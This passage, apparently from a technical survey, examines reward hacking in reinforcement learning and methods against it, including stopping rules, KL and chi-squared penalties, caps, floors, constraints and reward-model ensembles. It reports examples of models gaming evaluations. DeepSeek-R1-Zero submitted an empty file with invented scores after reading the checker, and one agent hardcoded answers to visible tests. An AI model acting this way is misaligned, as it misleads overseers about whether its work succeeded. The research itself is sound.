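The fall also occurs in small environments with no language or learned reward model. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, they represent each reward as an arrow in a space whose coordinates are how often a policy takes each action in each state.

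Suppose the cleaning robot cleans one room a day, and at first chooses it at random. The proxy gives 2 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The owner's true values are 2, 3 and 0. Training changes the probabilities of choosing each room in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
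| Kitchen reaches zero | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At first the robot replaces kitchen days with attic days, which raises both the proxy and the true return. Once it never cleans the kitchen, it can raise the proxy only by replacing bedroom days, and the true return falls. In geometric terms, training moves in the direction of the proxy's arrow until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, then moves along the edge. If the angle between the two arrows is under 90 degrees, the true return rises on the first stretch from any starting point inside the edges. The true return may fall after training changes direction at an edge, but a smaller angle makes that less likely.

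This leads to a stopping rule. The designer adds the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy's arrow to the largest angle they think possible between the two rewards. True return can't fall while the sum is below 90 degrees. In the example, the rewards are 49 degrees apart, and the direction along the edge is 60 degrees from the proxy's arrow. The sum is 109 degrees, so training should stop when the kitchen reaches zero. If the designer knew that the rewards were at most 25 degrees apart, training could safely continue.

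Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is a poor guide to how often human-designed rewards would fail. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

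The loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst true reward within the allowed angle. If the owner's true values were 3, 2 and 0, a designer who allowed for 49 degrees would stop when the kitchen reached zero and get 2.67, although continuing would have given 3. The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

Two preprints suggest more practical ways to decide when to stop. *SimHack* (2026) predicts, before training begins, when reward hacking will become detectable. Its predictions captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate and the number of responses sampled in training.

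The other, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models to answer medical questions, with a weak model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A reference panel of models provided a better measure of answer quality. Choosing the version with the highest training reward gave a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, a decline few users would have noticed. A separate stopping signal reduced the loss to at most 0.13%.

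### When a KL penalty fails

RLHF usually relies on a KL penalty instead of an explicit stopping rule. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the score settle sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

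Limiting the KL divergence may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that, if the errors are heavy-tailed and true reward is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and essentially no gain in true reward.

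Suppose the starting policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and these extreme scores are all errors. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about 10 by producing scores above t with probability 10/t. When t is 1,000, this takes one response in 100 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. When t is a million, it takes one response in 100,000 and a divergence of only 0.00015. Nearly every response is then as good as before, and a penalty on KL divergence is very small. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same strategy would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases.

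Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true reward if true reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually well. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.03, so a policy would gain little from that exploit. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply. The failure theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. The risk seems greater for hand-built measures with no upper limit, such as how many times faster a program runs.

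### Penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its positive correlation, r, with true reward under an ordinary policy, propose a penalty meant to keep that correlation intact. They penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of the new frequency divided by the old one, minus 1, over the states and actions the new policy visits. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

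gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the ordinary policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The penalty is very sensitive to rare behaviour. In the earlier example of 10,000 drivers, one stopped permanently on the ramp. A policy that always stops there has a KL divergence of 9.2 and a χ² of 9,999. The bound allows true reward to fall by up to about 27 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 26.

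Laidlaw and colleagues tried both kinds of penalty in the five cases where training on the proxy alone had done worse than an ordinary policy. The table gives median true reward.

| Case | Ordinary policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
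| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose case shows why visited states matter. Giving the slightly smaller insulin doses described earlier barely changes the agent's actions, but it greatly changes the patient's glucose levels. For a language model that writes a single response, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visited states, so only the change from KL to χ² could help, and the gain was small.

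These results are probably optimistic, because each figure uses the best penalty strength tried, and a designer who can't measure true reward wouldn't know which strength that was. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, but it needs a decent ordinary policy and limits how far the agent can improve on it. In the COVID case, the penalised policy's score stayed much closer to the ordinary policy's than to the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward.

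### Do larger or more capable models game more?

In Pan and colleagues' simulators, larger networks sometimes suddenly began to exploit a reward. Research on language models has not found a consistent effect of size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preprint, lists conflicting older results, including one in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than a model with 1 billion.

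The medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* included models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference panel judged the larger models' answers to be better, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate in all three models during training.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another preprint, found that larger models hacked less and that a better reward reduced hacking further. The best combination of model and reward, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), also a preprint, some training methods often suppressed reward hacking in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but increased it in models with 70 billion. That comparison used only ten runs at 70 billion parameters for each kind of misbehaviour.

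The kind of training seems to matter more than a model's size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. One task was to train and evaluate a classifier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission. The script never loaded the classifier, so the model submitted an empty file in its place, with invented scores.

R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then went through large-scale reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples. Thaman's design implies 180 tasks per model, so the percentages would correspond to 25 exploits for R1-Zero and 1 for V3. The gap is too large to be chance, but other differences in the later training may have contributed to it.

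Further training can also reduce gaming. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable model with extensive later training, took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though not significantly across all developers. GPT-5 and o4-mini hacked more often on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. Newer models do not always game less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

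Capability can reduce gaming by making the honest solution easier. In the preprint *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the less capable ones failed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

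Some of the gap clearly came from gaming. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. But an agent also produces a gap if it honestly tries to make the features work together and fails, so stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they are better programmers.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small projects still had large gaps. Letting the agents keep revising their code did not reliably close the gap, and the gap grew late in the search for Codex and Claude Code.

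Thaman similarly found that models which almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. If this pattern is general, a more capable model may game today's tasks less but start again when people give it harder ones. Removing the shortcuts reduced gaming more predictably. Changes such as hiding files the agent didn't need cut exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate.

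## Do floors and caps on weights and scores prevent gaming?

A designer can set limits in the reward so that no measure counts for too little or too much, rather than changing the agent's environment to remove shortcuts.

| Limit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight floor | A weight can't go below a set value | Brevity gets a weight of at least 0.2 |
| Weight cap | A weight can't go above a set value | Brevity gets a weight of at most 0.6 |
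| Score cap | A measure earns nothing more above a set level | Answers under 200 tokens earn no more for being even shorter |
| Score floor | A measure has to reach a set level | At least 95% of answers have to pass a safety check |

Limits on weights control how much of one measure the agent will give up for another. A cap on a score determines how far the agent has a reason to push that measure, and a floor sets how far it may let the measure fall.

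### What weight limits allow

If K weights add up to 1 and each has a floor of m, the largest weight any measure can have is 1 − (K − 1)m, with all the others at the floor. With three measures and a floor of 0.2, the largest weight is 0.6, which is three times the floor. The agent therefore never gains by giving up more than three points on one measure for one point on another.

A cap protects measures with small weights less than a floor does. With three measures and a cap of 0.6, a designer could still choose weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With K measures, a cap guarantees every measure some weight only if the cap is below 1/(K − 1), which is 0.5 for three measures. With two measures, a cap of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2 are the same rule.

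A floor is probably most useful when software sets the weights. SAW, the method of He and colleagues, has no floor. In the earlier example, where one measure got 97% of the weight, a floor of 0.2 would raise the other from 3% to 20%. But SAW lowers that weight to keep out noise, and a floor would let the noise back in.

A floor on a measure's weight does not prevent the measure's score from falling to 0. If scores run from 0 to 1, abandoning a measure with a weight of 0.2 lowers the total by at most 0.2. Suppose three measures have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, all at or above the floor, and an agent scores 0.7 on each. If it can raise the first score to 1 by letting the third fall to 0, it gains 0.18 on the first and loses 0.14 on the third, so its total rises by 0.04.

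Weight limits also do little to control a measure's influence unless the measures have comparable units and spreads. They can't protect an outcome that nobody measures, because it has no weight. If a measure is wrong, like the height of the brick's bottom face, a floor keeps it in the reward, while a cap at least limits how much reward the agent can get from it.

Sometimes the limits rule out the correct weights. In the driving example, a car earned 100 for a completed trip, and a designer who wanted 500,000 km between collisions had to set the crash penalty at 4,999,950. If completed trips and crashes are the two measures, a weight floor of 0.2 allows a ratio of at most 4 to 1, so the penalty can't exceed 400. With that penalty, a car that crashes once every 45 km scores the same as one that stays parked. A floor makes sense only if the measures are of similar importance.

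Few researchers seem to have tested weight limits directly on learned agents. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used an auxiliary weight of 0.1, in effect a tight cap. This delayed the smaller model's collapse into negative answers but didn't prevent it. Capping a measure's weight also doesn't always limit its influence, because GRPO can cancel the effect of a small weight.

### Scoring each outcome by its least favourable weights

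A designer who is unsure of the weights could judge each outcome by whichever allowed weights make it look worst. Every measure has to get at least m, which uses up Km of the total. The worst thing to do with the remaining 1 − Km is to put all of it on the lowest score, so

worst case = m × (sum of scores) + (1 − Km) × (lowest score).

If the floor m is 0, only the lowest score counts, a rule called maximin. If m is 1/K, where K is the number of measures, all the weights must be equal and the formula gives the plain average. With three measures and a floor of 0.2, scores of 1, 1 and 0 give a worst-case weighted average of 0.4, while three scores of 0.7 give 0.7.

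This rule can select balanced outcomes that no weighted sum selects. In the earlier example, an agent could achieve (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and no positive weights made (4, 4) the best. In the worst case, each extreme is worth 10m and the balanced outcome is worth 4, so the rule selects (4, 4) whenever m is below 0.4. A higher floor makes the rule less protective because it leaves less weight to put on the lowest score. With fixed weights, however, a higher floor increases the score an agent loses by neglecting a measure.

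The rule still doesn't solve the problem of short wrong answers. If correctness and brevity have the same floor, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both score m. Swapping the two measures doesn't change the score, so the rule meets the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem for any m strictly between 0 and 1/2, and in their model GRPO's average update still leads to guessing. The designer could give correctness a higher floor than brevity, but that means deciding which measure matters more, which the worst-case rule was supposed to avoid.

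*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies the same idea to the whole reward. It trains a policy against an adversarial reward with an explicit formula, and offers a linear version that is easier to interpret. The resulting policies had better worst-case performance than those from earlier methods. Because they were trained for worst-case performance, this result is less informative about how they would do on the reward a designer intends.

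### Capping the recommender's scores

Score caps work well in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, where uncapped optimisation of revenue and engagement quality drove diversity and well-being to zero. Suppose neither revenue (A) nor engagement quality (B) adds reward above a level c. An agent that raises both to c and then stops uses 2c² of the 100 units. If it takes equally from diversity (C) and well-being (D), each ends at √(50 − c²).

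| Cap on A and on B | C and D, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| None | 0 | 14.1 |

Any cap between 1 and 7 raises utility above its starting value of 16, and any cap between about 3.2 and 6.3 raises it to at least 19 out of a possible 20. The designers therefore don't need to know the best cap exactly, at least in this example.

Caps do need an agent that doesn't reduce other attributes needlessly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the proxy always rises when one of its attributes does, but a capped proxy stops rising at the cap. Once A and B reach 5, the agent has no reason either to destroy diversity or to preserve it. The state (5, 5, 0, 0) earns the full capped reward but has a utility of 10, which is worse than the uncapped result. Capping the total A + B at 10 would be even looser, since the agent could reach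 the cap with revenue alone.

A cap is also a good defence against rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised its average proxy reward by about 10 by scoring 1,000 on one response in 100. If the reward is capped at 5, such responses add at most 0.05 to the average.

But many of the exploits described so far happened under a capped score. The block-stacking robot flipped the brick even though its reward for height stopped rising at 3 cm. Li and colleagues' brevity reward was the same for nine tokens as for 199, and their models still shortened their outputs to nine. A cap removes the incentive to go too far with a measure, but agents still have an incentive to reach the cap the wrong way.

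### Rewards that level off

Above a hard cap, the reward doesn't distinguish between a good response and an excellent one. Some researchers have therefore used curves that flatten gradually. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the way developers usually fit reward models. The difference between two scores goes through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to give the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they train on the logarithm of that probability:

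u = log σ(r − r_ref)

A response 4 points below the reference gets −4.02, and one 2 points below gets −2.13. A response 2 points above gets −0.13, and one 4 points above gets −0.02. A two-point improvement therefore adds 1.89 below the reference but only 0.11 above it, so the model gains more from improving bad responses than good ones.

The curve also changes what happens when a developer adds up several measures. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference with probability 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores of both responses add up to the same total, because the second response's higher harmlessness score makes up for its lower helpfulness score. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead ranks the responses by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second.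 If judgements of the two properties are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They compared the sum of the transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. The transformed sum did better at every KL divergence, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. Since it also did better near the starting policy, where there was little hacking to prevent, part of the gain probably came from how it combines the measures. When they trained on a single reward, the transformed version also led to fewer answers formatted as lists and fewer that just told the user to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward encouraged. However, one of the two evaluators was a larger reward model fitted to the same preference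 data, so it might share some of the smaller reward model's errors.

The method's reference levels act as implicit weights. If the developer lowers the reference for harmlessness, that measure levels off sooner and training concentrates on helpfulness. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. A reference that is too low makes the reward level off while responses are still poor, and one that is too high leaves the reward almost unchanged.

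### How much do bounded rewards help?

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref) directly, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR). They also tried simple ceilings on the reward. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward, but a judge model preferred the responses more often.

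They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO under several versions of the reward. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length. It also gives the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.0 | 4.6 |
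| Raw | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6 | 4.8 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.1 |

The clipped reward did as badly as the raw one, and the model trained with it gave responses more than three times as long as before training. A possible reason is that the ceiling rose with the running mean as the model's scores increased. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rescaled reward's limits also moved and it did well. Still, the result shows that bounding a reward is not always enough to prevent gaming.

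The table exaggerates the benefit for a developer who monitors training. Each row describes a model after one pass through the data, and the model trained on the raw reward had collapsed long before then. Fu and colleagues say that PAR only slightly improves the best version reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer can be less precise about when to stop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't collapse even with the raw reward, and PAR helped it less.

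We can expect limited gains at the peak because a curve that always rises doesn't change how a reward model ranks the responses to one prompt. An exploit with the highest raw score also has the highest transformed score, so best-of-n sampling with that reward model alone still picks it. The curve matters in training because the objective subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that people would prefer to the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's likelihood relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed reward raises it by only 1%.

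PAR also had a smaller effect with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because PAR mainly stabilizes the network that predicts rewards, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. If half the responses in a group are 4 points above the reference and half are 6 points above, PAR gives them 0.982 and 0.998. GRPO then turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as with the raw scores, so the levelling off has no effect here.

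### Soft maximin

A practical drawback of strict maximin is that improving any measure except the lowest does not raise the overall score. Soft versions give the lowest score most, but not all, of the influence. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) applies a nonlinear function to each measure before adding the results, so that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The paper's best function combines an exponential for losses with a logarithm for gains.

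A function of this kind is ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses (where x is negative). A gain of 3 on one measure and a loss of 1 on another then add up to −0.33, while a gain of 0.5 on each adds up to 0.81. A plain sum would rank the first outcome higher, at 2 against 1. The logarithm keeps rising, so this is not strictly a score cap, and a large enough gain can still make up for a loss. The gain needed rises steeply with the size of the loss, from about 4.6 for a loss of 1 to about 195 million for a loss of 3.

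Smith and colleagues tested their function in small environments that earlier researchers had built for this kind of problem. Agents trained with it learned faster than agents trained with a threshold-based method in three of the four tasks, and performed as well by the end of training. We can infer little from these results about language models or about learned rewards that contain errors.

The choice of formula can matter. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a soft version of a rule that counts only the highest score. Reversing a sign turns it into soft maximin, an average in which each score J has a weight proportional to e^(−αJ). This is the plain average when α is 0 and close to the lowest score when α is very large, but in between it can reward an agent for doing worse. With α at 2, scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.21, while scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 average 0.23. The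 average rises because lowering the two good scores shifts weight to them from the zero. The worst-case formula with a weight floor doesn't have this fault, because it rises whenever any score does.

### Requiring a minimum score

A score floor directly requires a measure to reach some level. The agent maximises one measure subject to the others meeting their floors. In the recommender, suppose the designers can measure diversity and require it to be at least 5. An agent that maximises A + B then ends with 6.1 on A and B each, 5 on diversity and 0 on well-being, and utility is 17.2. If the designers also require at least 5 on well-being, utility reaches 20. Unlike the caps, the floors protect both attributes even if the agent is careless, but the designers have to be able to measure what they protect.

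Developers usually enforce such requirements with weights that adapt during training, called Lagrange multipliers. The agent trains on the main measure plus each constrained measure times its multiplier. After each round, the software updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (required score − actual score)

A multiplier can't go below zero. Suppose 95% of answers must pass a safety check, 85% pass now, and the step size is 2. The multiplier rises by 0.2, so safety counts for more in the next round. If the pass rate later reaches 97%, the multiplier falls by 0.04. The designer of the self-driving car could in principle state an acceptable collision rate and let the software find the penalty, instead of working out 4,999,950 by hand.

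If the requirement is impossible to meet, the multiplier never stops rising. When the best achievable pass rate is 93%, the multiplier rises by at least 0.04 every round and is at least 40 after 1,000 rounds. The agent is then training almost entirely on the safety check, which gives it a strong incentive to game the check.

A requirement on an average can also allow bad individual results. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a preprint, describes Safe RLHF as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limiting the expected harm. If the limit is 1, a policy can meet it even when one response in 100 scores 50 for harm, provided the others score 0. The preprint lists later methods that replace the average with stronger conditions, such as a guarantee that holds with high confidence or a constraint on the whole distribution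 of harm.

The three outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) show a related problem. Suppose the agent has to average at least 4 on the second measure and otherwise maximises the first. Choosing (10, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 10) 40% of the time averages (6, 4), which meets the requirement and beats (4, 4). No multiplier on the second measure makes (4, 4) the best choice, so training may switch between the extremes as the multiplier moves above and below 1. The policies meet the requirement when averaged over many rounds, but the one the developer ends up with may not.

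This also affects the theory of real systems. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier method guarantees safety only on average over training, and that nobody can average the parameters of large models this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), a preprint, changes the updates so the final policy converges. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time.

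*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead, which applies only when the expected harm exceeds the limit. For a score s that has to reach a level θ, a penalty of this kind with size λ is

−λ × max(0, θ − s) = λ × min(s, θ) − λθ.

The last term is constant, so this kind of score floor is the same as a score cap with a large weight. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, it can make a balanced outcome score highest among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the agent earns the first score plus λ times the second, with the second capped at 4, then (10, 0) is worth 10, (0, 10) is worth 4λ, and (4, 4) is worth 4 + 4λ. The balanced outcome scores highest whenever λ is above 1.5. This works only if the cap applies to each result separately. The designer again has to choose a weight, though any large enough value will do.

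### Holding each measure where it stops helping

Setting a floor and a cap at the same level holds a score at that level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writing the next line of an everyday conversation. One measure compared the reply's wording with that of a real person's reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The study used an average of several other metrics for the text's quality and variety in place of human judgement.

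When the model was trained on each of the two measures alone, its evaluation score rose at first and then fell as the measure kept improving. The proxy point is the level of the measure at which the evaluation score starts to fall. Because the measures are correlated, the best pair of levels for both together differed from the two separate proxy points. Using the joint levels as targets gave better results than using the separate ones.

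Moskovitz and colleagues then compared three ways of using these levels, all with adaptive multipliers.

| Rule for each measure | What the policy optimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach at least the proxy point | Staying close to the original model | Better than ordinary PPO |
| Stay at or below the proxy point | Both measures | Worse than the other two |
| Match the proxy point exactly | Staying close to the original model | Slightly the best at the end |

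With only a minimum, the intent measure drifted above its proxy point, which may explain why matching the level did slightly better. In the version that matches the level, the multiplier can become negative, so the model loses reward when a measure goes too high. The version with only a maximum pushed the model to increase both measures and also to keep them down, and its training was less stable.

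The comparison with ordinary PPO was fair in one respect, because the researchers used ten training runs to find the proxy points and another ten to find good fixed weights for PPO. Those weights suited the planned length of training, but when the researchers trained three times as long, the version that matched the proxy points held up better than PPO.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. Targets 10% too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final score, and targets 10% too high pushed the measures past the point where they were useful. The recommender example allowed much more error, since a cap could be 20% off and still give nearly the best utility.

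Moskovitz and colleagues limited the multipliers to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for exact matching. This is a weight cap in a learned agent, but they used it to keep the multipliers stable, not to prevent gaming. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a later replication with a learned reward model, found that the smooth function used to impose the limit made the multipliers slow to respond. They stayed high for too long after the model had met its target, so the paper replaced the function with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1.

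The experiment used one old model, one task and two measures, and its "true" objective was itself a set of automatic metrics. Results for larger models are less encouraging. Li and colleagues found that constrained training also reduced accuracy in their mathematics and programming tests, though they used different measures and targets.

### Putting one measure strictly first

Lexicographic priority ranks policies by the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. If correctness ranks above brevity, no gain in brevity can make up for any loss of correctness.

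A weighted sum can imitate a lexicographic rule only in simple cases. If correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1, weights of 2 and 1 rank the four possible results correctly. But the agent maximises its average score. If no response can be both correct and brief, it will therefore choose a brief guess over a longer attempt that would succeed less than half the time. A lexicographic rule that compares average correctness chooses the attempt however rarely it succeeds. Li and colleagues' gate, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, has the same effect in this case and gives the agent a single reward to train on.

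A strict ordering lets a tiny gain on the first measure outweigh any loss on the second. A policy with 80.1% accuracy beats one with 80.0%, even if its answers are ten times as long. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, so the second measure may never affect the choice, and noise in the first may decide it. A car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first will stay parked, because any driving carries some risk of a collision.

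A designer can soften the rule by adding a score floor, so that the first measure has priority only until it reaches a set level. The car could then drive once it expected fewer than one collision in 500,000 km. That removes the absurd result, but the designer again has to set a level. A wrong first measure also does more harm than it would in a weighted sum, because no other measure can outweigh it.

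### Reaching the level without the intent

An agent that has to meet a threshold will tend to do so in the easiest way. If 95% of answers have to pass a safety check, a model can refuse the hardest requests and answer the rest as before. If a program has to run fast, it can exit without solving the problem, as some programs did in Li and colleagues' tests. A stricter time limit made this worse in those tests, because no correct program could meet it.

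Thresholds also discard information. If every response in a GRPO group scores above a cap, the model learns nothing from that measure. This is intended when the cap is in the right place, but a cap that is too low stops improvement too early. If the reward for a score floor is pass or fail and no response passes, the model again learns nothing, like the robot arm that never stacked the bricks by chance. A multiplier on a graded score avoids this because the model can earn some reward for getting closer.

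All of these methods need someone to know roughly where the right level is. Wang and colleagues point out that finding proxy points requires access to the true objective, and Moskovitz and colleagues agree that this is a weakness. The latter reduced the work with a search that adjusts the targets during a single training run, checking the evaluation score from time to time. It worked about as well as the version that needed ten preliminary runs, although in one example it settled on a pair of levels that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. They note that with two measures, the range of possible levels was small enough for the search to start near a good pair by luck. The best level for one measure also depended on the other, so a developer who adds a third measure would probably have to find all the levels again.

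## Does using many measures or many possible weightings help?

To set a floor, a cap or a target, a designer needs some idea of how much of a measure is enough. A designer without that knowledge could instead score each result with several measures, in the hope that their faults cancel, or treat the weights as uncertain and look for behaviour that does acceptably under many possible weightings.

### Averaging several reward models

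An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, whose outputs a developer combines. Suppose each of K reward models makes errors with a variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

If five models have unrelated errors of equal variance, averaging their outputs reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5 because averaging doesn't reduce the errors that the models share.

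Averaging is also weak against a policy that exploits errors in a single reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares averaging with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores. The table applies these rules to invented scores.

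| Response | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.00 |

The average prefers the exploit that fools one model, and both cautious rules reject it. No rule rejects the exploit that fools all five.

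Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their five proxy reward models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels because people comparing responses often disagree at least that much.

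In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher, though the abstract gives 70% as the maximum. The gold score never fell with the two cautious rules, but with plain averaging it fell when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the fall, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% when the policy was penalized for variance. The policy trained on the average had apparently been moving towards responses that only some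 of the models overrated. Four models did about as well as five.

These results can't reveal an error that the proxies share with the gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) looked for errors that reward models share. Ensembles whose members were separately pretrained on general text generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and both kinds beat single reward models. But even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response. Pretraining several models also costs far more than fine-tuning several copies of one, so many developers can't afford to do it.

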